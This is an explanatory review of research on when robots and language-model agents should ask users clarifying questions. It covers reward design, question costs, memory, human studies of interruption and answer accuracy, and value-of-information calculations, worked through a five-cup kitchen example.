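The word "budget" is misleading because the agent can exceed it. The policy in the main results had a budget of K questions but asked 2.6 times that many. On a task that requires two questions, that is about three over budget, for a total penalty of around 0.16 points out of more than 20. A stricter limit would need a larger penalty or a rule that removes the question action once the budget runs out.

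A home robot would also have no way of knowing K, because calculating it requires the full list of objects and, in this work, probably the identity of the target. During training, the simulator supplies K and applies the penalty, and the agent gradually learns how many questions a scene usually needs. If a user wanted fewer interruptions, someone would have to install a different policy, because the user could not just give the trained agent a lower number.

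### Does asking need its own reward?

Ramrakhya and colleagues conclude from the reward experiments that agents like theirs need dense rewards, which arrive throughout an episode instead of only at the end. The evidence is strong for an agent that starts out unable to do the task. Suppose it has to go to the table, pick up the green cup, go to the coffee table and put the cup down. An agent choosing among 116 skills at random would pick those four in a row about once in 181 million attempts, and training lasted 50 million steps. Allowing for detours between the skills improves the odds, but the agent would still be rewarded too rarely to learn much. When success was the only reward, the trained agent succeeded in 0% of episodes.

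That failure concerns fetching as much as asking. The experiment with subgoal rewards tests asking more directly, because that agent did learn to fetch objects. In unseen scenes, it asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and still did no better than chance. Evidently it had not learned to use the answers to choose a cup.

Even so, this comparison changes two things at once. The simpler reward gave points for going to the target, and the full reward added incentives to find all the candidate cups and to ask useful questions. An agent that has seen only one of two green cups can ask a good question and still bring the wrong cup, so some of the 55-point improvement may come from better searching. Training an agent with the search incentive but not the question incentive would have shown how much.

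Another missing experiment would start reinforcement learning from the imitation-trained agent. That agent already succeeded in 48% of unseen scenes, so a reward for success alone would arrive in about half of its episodes, and the agent could learn from how those episodes differed from its failures. The 0% result doesn't show whether this would be enough to teach it to ask better questions, because that result came from an agent that hadn't first been trained by imitation.

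### Learning what a question is worth from its results

Evidence from text-only assistants suggests that an agent can learn to ask questions without anyone labelling them as useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents for tasks such as planning travel and handling airline customers, and judges a question by whether the task turns out better when the agent asks it.

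In one example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose.

CLEAT measures this difference by running the same situation more than once. Training pauses at some point in a conversation and tries out two continuations. In one, the agent first asks about a particular item, such as the arrival time, and then carries on. In the other, it carries on as it normally would, and it may still ask questions of its own. The residual query value is the difference between the average results:

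value of asking = average result after asking − average result when carrying on

In the cup example, suppose the robot knows that the target is green and has found both green cups, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0. If the robot would otherwise guess, carrying on yields 0.5 on average. Asking whether the cup is on the counter yields 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If the robot would have asked about the location anyway, carrying on also yields 1, and the value of prompting it to ask is zero. The value is also zero if the robot hears the answer and then picks a cup at random. The answer contains one bit of information in all three cases, so information gain does not distinguish between them.

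The last case also shows why the value of a question changes during training. The value rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as the agent gets better at managing alone. CLEAT therefore keeps collecting new comparisons while the agent learns.

The comparisons train both a controller and the agent. The controller, a small separate model, learns to predict the value of each possible question from the conversation so far. The agent learns from how much better or worse each continuation turned out than carrying on without asking. The controller's predictions are never part of the agent's reward, so the agent isn't rewarded for a question just because it looks promising.

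The predictions influence which questions the program tries, and this could bias the agent's training. CLEAT corrects for this the way a pollster corrects for interviewing too many people from one group. If the agent would choose a question 10% of the time and the program tries it 50% of the time, the result gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

After training, the controller asks the available question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. Otherwise it hands over to the agent for the rest of the conversation.

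Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested the method in ten settings with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows four of them. The travel and airline columns show the share of tasks completed. "Spotting vague requests" shows how often the agent correctly judged whether an instruction lacked something, and "Missing details" shows how often it answered correctly when the user's request was incomplete.

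| Training | Travel | Airline | Spotting vague requests | Missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 23.8% | 65.7% | 38.7% |
| Imitation | 50.5% | 25.8% | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward based on information gained | 43.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| Reward for the task's outcome | 42.3% | 24.3% | 66.1% | 39.7% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 35.0% | 84.0% | 48.4% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings, although it led the best alternative by less than one point in two of them. The agent in the fourth row is the most direct test of whether dense rewards are needed. It attempted each task several times, and training reinforced the attempts that turned out better than the others. It received no reward specifically for asking questions. It still improved on the untrained model in all ten settings, but by less than 1.5 points in four of them. Rewarding only the outcome can therefore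 work, but the improvement is often small.

The important difference from Ask-to-Act is that the untrained text agent already completed about a quarter of the travel and airline tasks, so it had successes to learn from. It also didn't have to search a house. CLEAT still scores individual questions, but it does so by comparing outcomes, whereas in Ask-to-Act Llama 3 had to judge in advance which questions would help. Both methods provide a way to tell whether a particular question contributed to success, which a reward for success alone does not.

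CLEAT also improved the agent itself. After training, the agent completed 59.5% of the travel tasks without the controller, nine points more than the best alternative method. Leaving the controller fixed during training lowered the average in all six settings tested, by 1.3 to 6.7 points. A variant that used estimated information gain to decide which questions to try did worse than CLEAT's own guidance in all six settings. In the airline and telecom settings it did worse than no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

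A robot with the five cups could in principle learn this way, since a simulator can rerun an episode with the robot in the same spot and the same target. Each comparison would take much longer, though, because the robot would have to search for, fetch and deliver a cup several times. In a real home, nobody can replay the conversation without the question to see what would have happened. CLEAT also chooses what to ask about from a ready-made list, and all its users were simulated.

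Another gap in the method's rule for when to ask is that it accounts for the user's time only if the benchmark penalizes each exchange. Without a penalty, the controller will ask a question whenever it predicts any benefit, however small.

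## Asking, looking or remembering

A robot that lacks a fact has to work out where to get it. Moving the camera can reveal a label on the far side of a medicine box, but not which medicine the user wants. Liu and Yang base their method on this difference between missing evidence and missing intent.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that a robot may have to handle an object to find out what it is made of, or a closed container to find out what is inside, because no viewpoint reveals either. The survey recommends that the robot ask the user when a well-aimed question would settle the matter at a lower cost than sensing. This can apply even to facts the robot could find for itself. For example, if the user mentions that there is another red cup on the table, the robot doesn't have to go and look.

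### Observe, ask or select

Liu and Yang's robot arm has a camera on its hand. After each view, a vision-language model receives the instruction, the views so far and any conversation with the user. It then chooses whether to look from a new viewpoint, ask a question or select an object. The robot can look again after the user answers. The model chooses among the three options without a formula for weighing them.

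The experiment tested four methods once each in nine tabletop scenes, for a total of 36 trials. In five scenes, the target was in view but a detail that helped identify it was not, such as a letter on top of a box or the volume number of a book. In two others, three medicine boxes were in view and the robot had to learn which one the user wanted. In the last two, the requested medicine was outside the camera's view.

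| Method | Right object, out of 9 | Extra camera views | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from the first view | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about the likeliest object | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask about a visible attribute | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Observe, ask or select | 9 | 32 | 3 |

The full method asked few questions but needed many views, half of them to find the volume number of a single book. In the five scenes with a hidden detail, it used 25 views and no questions. Both asking methods also found the right object in all five, with one question each. Liu and Yang do not report how long the views took, so it is unclear whether looking or asking was more efficient.

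The difference between seven and nine comes entirely from the two scenes where medicine is out of view. These scenes show that looking can be necessary, but they don't show how often it is.

One of these scenes also shows how a poor set of options can lead to a misleading answer. The user wanted digestive tablets that the robot could not see. One asking method described a visible box and asked if the user meant it, and the user said yes. The other offered two visible objects, and the user chose one. The full method told the user that the tablets were not in view, and when the user named them again, the robot kept searching.

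Each method had only one trial per scene, so a single lucky result could change the totals noticeably. The scoring was also generous in one preference scene. The user asked for something to treat stomach and intestinal problems, which could describe two of the three boxes, a probiotic and a digestive aid. Liu and Yang let the user's reply define the target, so the trial counted as correct.

### Choosing before looking

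As in the earlier example, a robot that asks about colour after seeing only the counter may get a true answer and still take the wrong cup. If it hears that the cup is red, it calculates that its uncertainty has fallen from 1.58 bits to zero, but one bit remains because there is also a red cup on the table. Better questions about the three visible cups would not help. Overall, the robot can bring the right cup only when the target is on the counter, which is three times in five.

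The robot's mistake was to choose a cup before it had looked; asking the question did no harm. If it had remembered the answer and walked to the table, it would have found the second red cup and known to ask about location.

*ProCompNav* measures how much it helps an agent to collect candidate objects before choosing one. All the agents compared use the same underlying model and run in simulated homes from CoIN-Bench. An agent that judged each object as soon as it found it, as AIUTA does, succeeded in 10.5% of episodes. Another agent, which collected candidates first and asked the user about each one, succeeded in 17.5%. ProCompNav's own agent also collected candidates first, but it compared them with each other and asked yes/no questions that split the group, and it succeeded in 23.7%.

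Waiting therefore added seven points, and comparing the candidates added another six. But waiting without comparing them burdened the user with more questions. In episodes with at least one question, the agent that asked about every candidate averaged 4.1 questions, while the one that compared them averaged 2.2 and the one that did not wait averaged 1.2.

The robot also has to walk further. ProCompNav's agent keeps searching until it has found five candidates or used 400 of its 500 steps. In its successful episodes, the shortest possible route was on average about 30% as long as the path it took. For the agent that did not wait, it was about 43%. The five-candidate rule suits the kitchen with five cups, but in a home with two cups the robot would keep looking for a third until step 400.

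A long search may still miss the target. In 436 of the ProCompNav agent's 634 failures, the target never entered the collection. GPT-4o had a similar problem in the task that Ramrakhya and colleagues designed, where its success fell steeply when it had to find the objects itself.

### Looking for too long

A robot can also wait too long to ask. Suppose it searches the kitchen, the living room and two bedrooms to find every cup before asking which one the user wants, and the user answers "the green one on the kitchen table". If it had asked at the kitchen door, it could have skipped the living room and bedrooms.

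TANDEM, the navigation agent in *Ask When It Pays*, asks which room or area to search mainly in the first 30% to 40% of an episode. Its requests for directions are spread more evenly. After receiving directions, it explored 22% less area than before on easy tasks and 48% less on hard ones, over comparable stretches of the search. An agent might narrow its search later in an episode anyway, so the answers may account for only part of the reduction.

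A cleaner test would vary only when the answer arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with software agents in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed one piece of information from an instruction and supplied it partway through the work, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. For tasks that involve using software tools, the table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

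| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal was almost as useful 10% of the way through the task as at the start, but it lost most of its value by 30% and was worthless by 70%. Each kind of information had only five to 28 pairs of task and model, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

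Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment)

If four of the agent's first ten actions rested on a wrong guess about the goal, the answer can be worth at most 60% of its original value. A robot looking for a cup is less affected at first, because much of its search would be the same whichever cup the user wanted. A wrong guess matters much only when the robot picks up a cup and carries it away. The best time to ask "which cup?" is therefore probably after the robot has seen the likely places and before it picks anything up. If the home is large, the robot should ask about the location sooner.

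The models that Gulati and colleagues tested did not time their questions well when left to themselves. Each model did 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### One price list for three kinds of action

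To choose between a question and a walk, a robot needs to measure both on the same scale. ESearch-R1, the agent that Zhou and colleagues presented in December 2025, learns from a single list of costs:

- Travel costs 1.0 per unit of distance.
- A question costs 0.5 × (1 + 0.2N), where N is the number of questions the agent has already asked.
- Looking something up in the agent's memory of what it has seen costs 0.01.

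The first question costs 0.5, the second 0.6, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.8. With the five cups, asking about colour and then, if necessary, location costs 0.98 on average, compared with 1.72 for pointing at the cups in turn. Going to the table and back costs more than either if the trip is two units long.

In one of the paper's examples, a scene contains several screwdrivers. The agent asks which one the user wants and learns it's the Phillips. It then checks its memory, finds that it saw a Phillips on the workbench, and goes straight there. The question and the lookup together cost 0.51, about as much as half a unit of travel.

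These costs largely determine the best strategy in advance. Checking memory has almost no cost and a first question has a low one, so an agent that minimises total cost should check its memory and ask before it walks. Zhou and colleagues also varied the cost of travel, the base cost of a question and the rate at which that cost rises, and ESearch-R1 kept its advantage at every setting they tried. But the cost formula does not adapt to circumstances, whereas a real user might be in a hurry one day and busy on the phone the next.

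### How ESearch-R1 learned to save effort

ESearch-R1 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It first learned by imitation from expert examples that included written reasoning. It then practised with a version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts one task several times. Its choices involve some randomness, so the attempts differ.
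2. A program scores each attempt by its reward for the task minus its total cost.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps one unusual group from changing the model too much.

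Many older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Suppose success is worth 5 points and the model makes four attempts at finding a cup:

| Attempt | Result | Cost | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks once, checks memory, travels 1 unit | Right cup | 1.51 | 3.49 | 1.16 |
| Travels 3 units without asking | Right cup | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
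| Asks twice, travels 2 units | Right cup | 3.10 | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Travels 1 unit and guesses | Wrong cup | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.60 |

Of the three successful attempts, the one with the smallest penalty gets by far the strongest reinforcement. The guess has an even smaller penalty but scores lowest because it fails. If all four attempts had the same score, each would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

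Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on 330 tasks in 30 simulated environments it had not seen in training. The table shows averages over five runs, with the cost averaged over successful episodes. The combined score increases with success and decreases with cost.

| Agent | Success rate | Cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks once, then searches | 18.9% | 4.2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted only | 21.3% | 3.7 | 0.11 |
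| Ask-to-Act method, adapted | 44.0% | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted only | 56.5% | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, prompted only | 60.0% | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| ESearch-R1 | 61.5% | 1.6 | 0.59 |
| ESearch-R1, imitation only | 59.2% | 2.3 | 0.53 |
| ESearch-R1 without memory | 52.0% | 2.3 | 0.52 |
| ESearch-R1 without questions | 10.5% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

ESearch-R1 succeeded about as often as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best of the other agents. The gap of 1.5 points is smaller than the spread between runs, which was 1.6 points for ESearch-R1 and 2.3 for the larger Qwen model. ESearch-R1's cost was about half of Qwen's, at 1.6 compared with 3.3, and 36% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Part of this advantage probably comes from training, because ESearch-R1 was trained with the same costs that the test used and the prompted models were not.

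The results also help answer what reinforcement learning adds to an agent that has already learned by imitation, a question Ask-to-Act left open. Here, reinforcement learning raised success by only 2.3 points but cut the cost by 30%. Afterwards, the agent travelled less and consulted its memory more.

ESearch-R1 tends to ask before it travels, while ProCompNav's agent searches first, and each did better than competing methods. Their simulated users help explain why both approaches worked. In ESearch-Bench, the simulated user may answer the first question with the target's colour and location, which the agent can use before it has seen the object, though the user becomes less helpful with further questions. ProCompNav's agent asks only yes/no questions, so it needs to see the candidates first to know which question would divide them.

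ESearch-R1 could still act too soon. In a scene with several bottles, it asked one question, set off without asking another or checking its memory, and chose the wrong bottle.

### What the cost figures hide

The average in the cost column excludes failed episodes. The agent that cannot ask questions has the lowest cost, 1.0, but it failed in almost 90% of episodes. The few tasks it completed were probably those in which a nearby object happened to be the target. Similarly, a robot that walks one unit and grabs the first of five cups it reaches would be right one time in five. Its cost per success would be 1.0 if failed trips were excluded and 5.0 if they were counted.

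The drop to 10.5% may also exaggerate how much questions help. With two to five candidates, a robot that picked one at random and reached it would succeed 20% to 50% of the time. The agent without questions did worse than that, perhaps because it had learned to depend on answers. An agent trained from the start without them might show a smaller drop.

The combined score does take failures into account:

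combined score = success rate × 2.0 / max(cost, 2.0)

The fraction is 1 for any cost below 2.0, so ESearch-R1 gets no more credit for its average of 1.6 than it would for 2.0. Zhou and colleagues based this limit on the average cost of an optimal attempt at their validation tasks, so it is odd that their agent's average was lower. Perhaps the tasks it completed were the easier ones.

Some of the published scores do not follow from this formula. It gives 0.62 for ESearch-R1 and 0.45 for the version without memory, but the published scores are 0.59 and 0.52. Scoring each episode separately could explain why the published score is lower for ESearch-R1, but not why it is higher for the version without memory. With a success rate of 52%, a score of 0.52 would require every success to have a cost of 2.0 or less, which is impossible if the average was 2.3.

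The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent. One passage says reinforcement learning reduced the cost from 2.4 to 1.8, while the tables give 2.3 to 1.6, the figures used here. Another says prompted agents succeeded about 22% of the time with three or four distractors, but in the tables only the smallest one did that badly, and the other three reached 56% to 59%. ESearch-R1 still has the lowest cost of the agents with a high success rate, but small differences in the combined score mean little.

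*Ask When It Pays* scores each episode separately, so an agent gets no credit for failing with little effort. A failure scores zero, and each question lowers the score of a success. However, the score does not account for how far the agent walks.

### Remembering what the user said

ESearch-R1's memory holds what the agent has seen. A robot can also remember what people have told it, so it doesn't have to ask again. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that remembers both. A harness is the software that supplies an AI model with information, carries out the actions it chooses and stores what it learns.

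Thea keeps a list of the objects it has seen. Each entry gives the object's name, such as "cup_2", its rough position and when the robot last saw it. If the user asks for the red cup and the list contains three cups, the model can call up a stored picture of each and check the colour. It should ask the user only if neither these records nor the current camera view show which cup the user means. The question can include pictures of the candidates.

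In one demonstration, a user asked a robot for a bottle of water. The robot went to the drinks area, moved closer and saw several drinks but no plain water. On its third turn, it asked which drink to bring, and the user chose orange juice.

When a task ends, a language model picks out anything worth keeping from the task's notes. The harness saves the entries that score above a confidence threshold and loads them at the start of later tasks. Wang and colleagues intend this memory to hold settled answers as standing preferences, so the robot does not ask the same question twice.

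The orange juice example shows how this could go wrong. The user chose juice because there was no water. If the robot recorded "prefers orange juice" and used that the next time someone asked for a drink, it would be treating a second choice as a lasting preference. *CarryOn* (2026), another system for household robots, tries to prevent this kind of mistake by instructing its language model to save lasting facts but not passing wishes, such as not wanting meat today. It also keeps a separate file for each user, so that it does not apply one person's preferences, such as a favourite cup, to everyone.

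Even when a user has a real habit, the robot may still need to ask. Suppose the user usually drinks from the white cup. Under the rewards that Yang and colleagues used for their grasping robot, bringing the white cup without asking is better only if the probability that the user wants it exceeds about 95%, because those rewards penalize a wrong object much more than a question. At 60%, the robot should still ask, starting with the white cup.

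Wang and colleagues tested whether their robots could complete deliveries and judge the results of their own actions. They did not measure how many repeat questions the memory prevented, or how often an old answer led a robot to bring the wrong thing.

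## What questions cost the people who answer them

Answering a robot takes time and attention, and someone who has to do it often may lose patience. In most of the simulations described so far, the designers chose a single penalty to represent all of this. Experiments with people have measured some of these effects separately, though several used robots for tasks other than fetching the right cup.

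### Time and mental effort

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot. They moved the robot's arm to show it how to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. They then answered two questions about each skill, and the kind of question was different for each skill.

| Skill | Example of a question | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who ranked it easiest |
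|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | "Can I pour cereal like this?", after which Simon poured | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 10 |
| Soda | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 5 |
| Salt | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 3 |

The cereal question took the least time to answer. But participants had to watch the whole movement before they could answer, so question and answer together took 17.4 seconds, slightly more than the 16.7 seconds for the soda question. The same question can also take one user much longer to answer than another. A few participants, none of them native English speakers, did not understand the soda question until the experimenter repeated it. Without them, the average time to answer it was 4.1 seconds.

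The evidence on mental effort is weaker. If people had no preference, differences in the ease rankings at least this large would still turn up about one time in five. One participant said the cereal question had an obvious answer, whereas the soda question "actually made me think". Yet 13 of the 18 chose the soda questions as the smartest, which is unlikely to be due to chance. People may think a question is smart and still find it harder to answer. Some of the difference may also come from the skills, since pouring soda could be harder to explain than pouring cereal.

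### Interruption

Simon asked questions only when the participant invited them, so it never interrupted anyone. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions In Human-Robot Teaming*, studied a robot that did interrupt people. Each of 30 participants completed 15 trials in a room 8 metres square, memorising a sequence of ten objects while walking to one of four goals. The robot had to find out which goal, because each goal required a different pen for writing the sequence down.

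The robot asked its question from 1.2 to 5 metres away, either at the start of the trial or partway through. It named one goal and asked if that was the person's, asked whether the goal contained a square, or asked "what is your goal?" If the four goals are equally likely, asking for the goal directly yields 2 bits of information, and naming one goal yields only 0.81.

The questions did not measurably harm people's memory of the sequence, but participants still felt interrupted in some conditions. *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya et al., 2023) also found no significant change in performance. Its 39 participants monitored several remote robots and occasionally had to correct a robot's fault or deal with a message.

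Interruptions may still burden people in ways these scores miss, because people can keep up their performance by concentrating harder. The participants had also set time aside for an experiment, unlike someone who is busy cooking when the robot asks a question.

A robot could wait for a better moment if it could recognise one. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) describes earlier attempts to recognise such moments. Some relied on detailed knowledge of the person's task, and others used an open office door as a sign that the person inside was willing to talk.

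### Annoyance

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared three rules for when a learning robot asks questions: at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher tells it to. Cakmak and Thomaz report that people in their earlier experiments did not enjoy a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignored the ones they considered bad. The volunteers who drove Fong and colleagues' robot behaved similarly.

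In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) studied what makes people willing to help a robot again. Their robot has no arms, so it needs someone to press lift buttons or make coffee. In a web survey, 50 people imagined that the robot had come to their office for help. Their willingness to help depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked and how many times it had asked that week. All three effects were statistically significant.

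Needless requests made people less willing to help again. When participants imagined walking to the lift and finding nobody there, 69% said they would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% when they imagined finding someone who could have helped instead. A needless question about a cup might have a similar but smaller effect, since saying "green" takes less effort than walking to a lift. The survey recorded people's predictions, which may differ from what they would do after a month with the robot.

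People in the survey took account of requests over a whole week, while the simulated user in ESearch-Bench tires only within a single task.

### What people ask when they play the robot

Designers sometimes use human questions as a model. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2021), 22 people controlled a virtual robot on a spacecraft. They had to put six tools in the right containers, but the room held 18 tools with invented names such as "megaband module". They could text a commander, an experimenter who gave standardised replies.

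They needed an average of 1.72 questions to resolve each ambiguity. Half of their messages were open questions, such as what colour a tool was, and only 15% were yes/no questions. They asked about colour most often, even though only half the tools varied in colour. In another experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, 12 people learned simple tasks from videos, and 81% of their questions were yes/no. These learners could ask yes/no questions to check their guesses because they had seen each task done, whereas someone looking for a megaband module had no basis for a guess.

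Gervits and colleagues used their findings to build a program that chooses questions. It first finds the smallest set of properties that tells all the objects apart. It then asks the question whose possible answers have the highest entropy. With the five cups, "What colour is it?" scores 1.52 bits, while yes/no questions about colour average 0.92, so the program would ask the open question.

In a simulation of the spacecraft, the program needed 1.75 questions per object, about the same as people. A simpler program that asked about unknown properties at random needed 2.75. The simulated commander always answered correctly, so the test shows how few questions a robot needs when every answer is right. Neither the simulation nor the human study measured the burden of answering, since the commander was simulated and the human participants asked the questions.

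### Answers that are wrong or incomplete

Real partners make mistakes, and the robot's wording can affect how many. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied this in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* by adding different kinds of information to a robot's questions. Cakmak and Thomaz cite the study as showing how such additions improve people's accuracy. In the kitchen, the robot might replace "Which cup?" with "I can see red, green and white cups, and I think you want a red one. Is that right?" The user then learns which cups the robot knows about, but has to listen to a longer question.

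An answer can also be true only some of the time. In the experiment with Simon, nearly everyone answered with a plain yes or no. Some doubted that the robot would understand more, and added the details in a questionnaire afterwards. One had said yes to a way of pouring that would work only with a full box of cereal. Robots in public places face the opposite problem, because the answers they get can be unexpectedly rich. In *I Can't Help Myself!* (Liang, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), a robot asked strangers for directions, and the kinds of spatial information in their replies varied widely.

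If an answer is incomplete, the robot can ask a follow-up question. *Asking Follow-Up Clarifications to Resolve Ambiguities in Human-Robot Conversation* (Dogan, Torre and Leite, 2022) is about such questions. A thesis, *Robots That Understand Natural Language Instructions and Resolve Ambiguities*, gives the example of several mugs in one place, which a robot can tell apart by asking about colour or position. Each follow-up takes time and interrupts the user again, so a first question that people can answer reliably spares them both.

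### Choosing questions that people find easy

Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, built a system that takes ease of answering into account. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, records six attributes of each candidate: colour, size, shape, text, material and illustration. The system then chooses a question as follows:

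1. Treat all candidates as equally likely, and calculate the information gain from asking about each attribute.
2. Discard any attribute with a gain of zero.
3. Choose the attribute with the highest gain.
4. If several attributes tie, choose the one that people find easiest for that category of object.
5. Have Gemini write a short question that lists the options, such as a red, an orange or a white book.
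6. If more than one candidate remains after the answer, repeat the process with those.

The ease rankings come from a survey in which 1,200 people looked at a picture of an object, closed it, and ranked the object's attributes by how memorable and useful for identification they were. For cups, colour came first with an average rank of 1.45, followed by illustration (2.03), shape (2.05), text (2.60), material (3.19) and size (4.51). For books and drinks, text came first.

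To test the system, Terashima and colleagues photographed 120 scenes on a university campus and recruited people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant saw a photograph, an ambiguous instruction and three questions, one from each of three methods. They answered all three questions and ranked them by ease. Gemini then used each answer to mark the target in the photograph. An attempt counted as a success if the overlap between the marked area and the correct area was at least 80% of their combined area.

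| How the question was chosen | Right object | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini wrote any question it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Gemini chose one attribute to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, with ease as a tie-breaker | 88.5% | 1.36 |

The full system was the most accurate and its questions were the easiest to answer, but the test does not show how much the ease rankings contributed, because Terashima and colleagues did not include a version that used information gain alone and broke ties at random. The three methods also differed in ways unrelated to choosing an easier attribute. In the paper's example with books, the full system and the other method limited to one attribute both asked about colour, but the other method asked which colour the user would like, while the full system listed red, orange and white.

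The success rate also combines two kinds of error, since either the participant or Gemini could have misunderstood. The paper does not report the number of participants in this test, so the margin of error is unknown. Participants could look at the photograph as they answered, which is easier than remembering a cup from another room.

The test used only scenes in which a single well-chosen attribute identifies the target. The five-cup kitchen would not qualify, because asking about colour can still leave two red or two green cups, and location is not one of the six attributes. If the answer was red, the system would have no useful question left unless the two red cups differed in some other way.

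### How errors change the best question

The system considers ease only to break ties, so it will choose a hard question over an easy one if the hard one gains even slightly more information. Suppose the five cups are all slightly different sizes. If users always answer correctly, asking which size they want gains 2.32 bits and identifies the cup at once, while asking about colour gains 1.52 bits. The system would therefore ask about size, even though people ranked it last for cups.

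Now suppose that users are wrong about size 30% of the time and about colour 5% of the time, with the wrong answers spread evenly over the other options. These rates are assumptions, since the survey ranked the attributes but did not count mistakes. To allow for errors, the robot subtracts the part of the variation in answers that comes from mistakes:

gain = H(answer) − H(answer, if the target were known)

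For size, the five answers are equally likely, so the first term is 2.32 bits. Even if the robot knew the target, it would be unsure what the user would say, because the correct answer has a probability of 0.70 and each of the four wrong ones 0.075. The entropy of that distribution is 1.48 bits, so the gain is 2.32 − 1.48 = 0.84 bits.

| Question | Assumed error rate | Gain with perfect answers | Gain with errors |
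|---|---|---|---|
| "Which size is it?" | 30% | 2.32 bits | 0.84 bits |
| "What colour is it?" | 5% | 1.52 bits | 1.20 bits |

Colour is now the better first question. The two would be equal if users were wrong about size 20% of the time.

A robot that asks about size and takes the cup the user describes would be right 70% of the time. If it asks about colour and then, when necessary, location, with a 5% error rate for each, it would be right 91% of the time. But if the user will answer only one question, size is still the better one to ask about, because asking only about colour would usually leave two cups to guess between, and the robot would be right 57% of the time. Narrowing the choice raises a question's information gain, but it is useful only if the robot can ask again.

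A robot that took these error rates into account would have less need for a tie-breaking rule, because unreliable answers would already lower a question's gain. Researchers could measure the rates by showing people a scene, hiding it, asking about each attribute and counting the mistakes. This would not measure the effort of answering, since people can find a question tiring and still answer it correctly.

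### Too many questions or too many mistakes

In the fetching experiment by Whitney and colleagues, the robot that asked only when unsure was faster than one that always asked. When the items were close together and therefore easy to confuse, it was also more accurate than one that never asked.

Researchers cannot tell from speed and accuracy whether people mind unnecessary questions more than mistakes. They could give the same people one robot that asks too often and another that sometimes brings the wrong cup, and let them choose which to keep. The studies by Cakmak and Thomaz, Mannem and colleagues, and Terashima and colleagues did not make this comparison. They varied how, when or what the robot asked, but no participant had to put up with a mistake that a question might have prevented.

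Those three studies did not measure trust either. The closest evidence is a ranking of Simon's questions by smartness, where 11 of the 18 participants put requests for another demonstration last. A poor question may make a robot look less capable, but so may bringing the wrong cup, and the ranking did not compare the two.

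## Putting a price on each question

A simulated user doesn't lose patience, and if questions carry no penalty, an agent has every reason to keep asking them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a result from the 1960s that an agent that uses an answer as well as possible cannot expect to do worse for having heard it. A navigation agent could ask for directions at every junction and reach the right cup without searching for anything. Its success rate would be high, but mostly because the simulated user had told it where to go.

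A penalty for each question gives the agent a reason to stop asking. Choosing the size of the penalty is hard. The human studies measured seconds, willingness to help and annoyance, but none produced a number that a designer could subtract from an agent's score.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the right cup earns 10 points, a wrong cup earns nothing and each question costs c points. The five cups are equally likely and the user answers truthfully. A question is worth the improvement it brings to the robot's choice:

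value of a question = expected best score after the answer − best expected score now

The robot should ask a question when this value is greater than c. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language-model agents.

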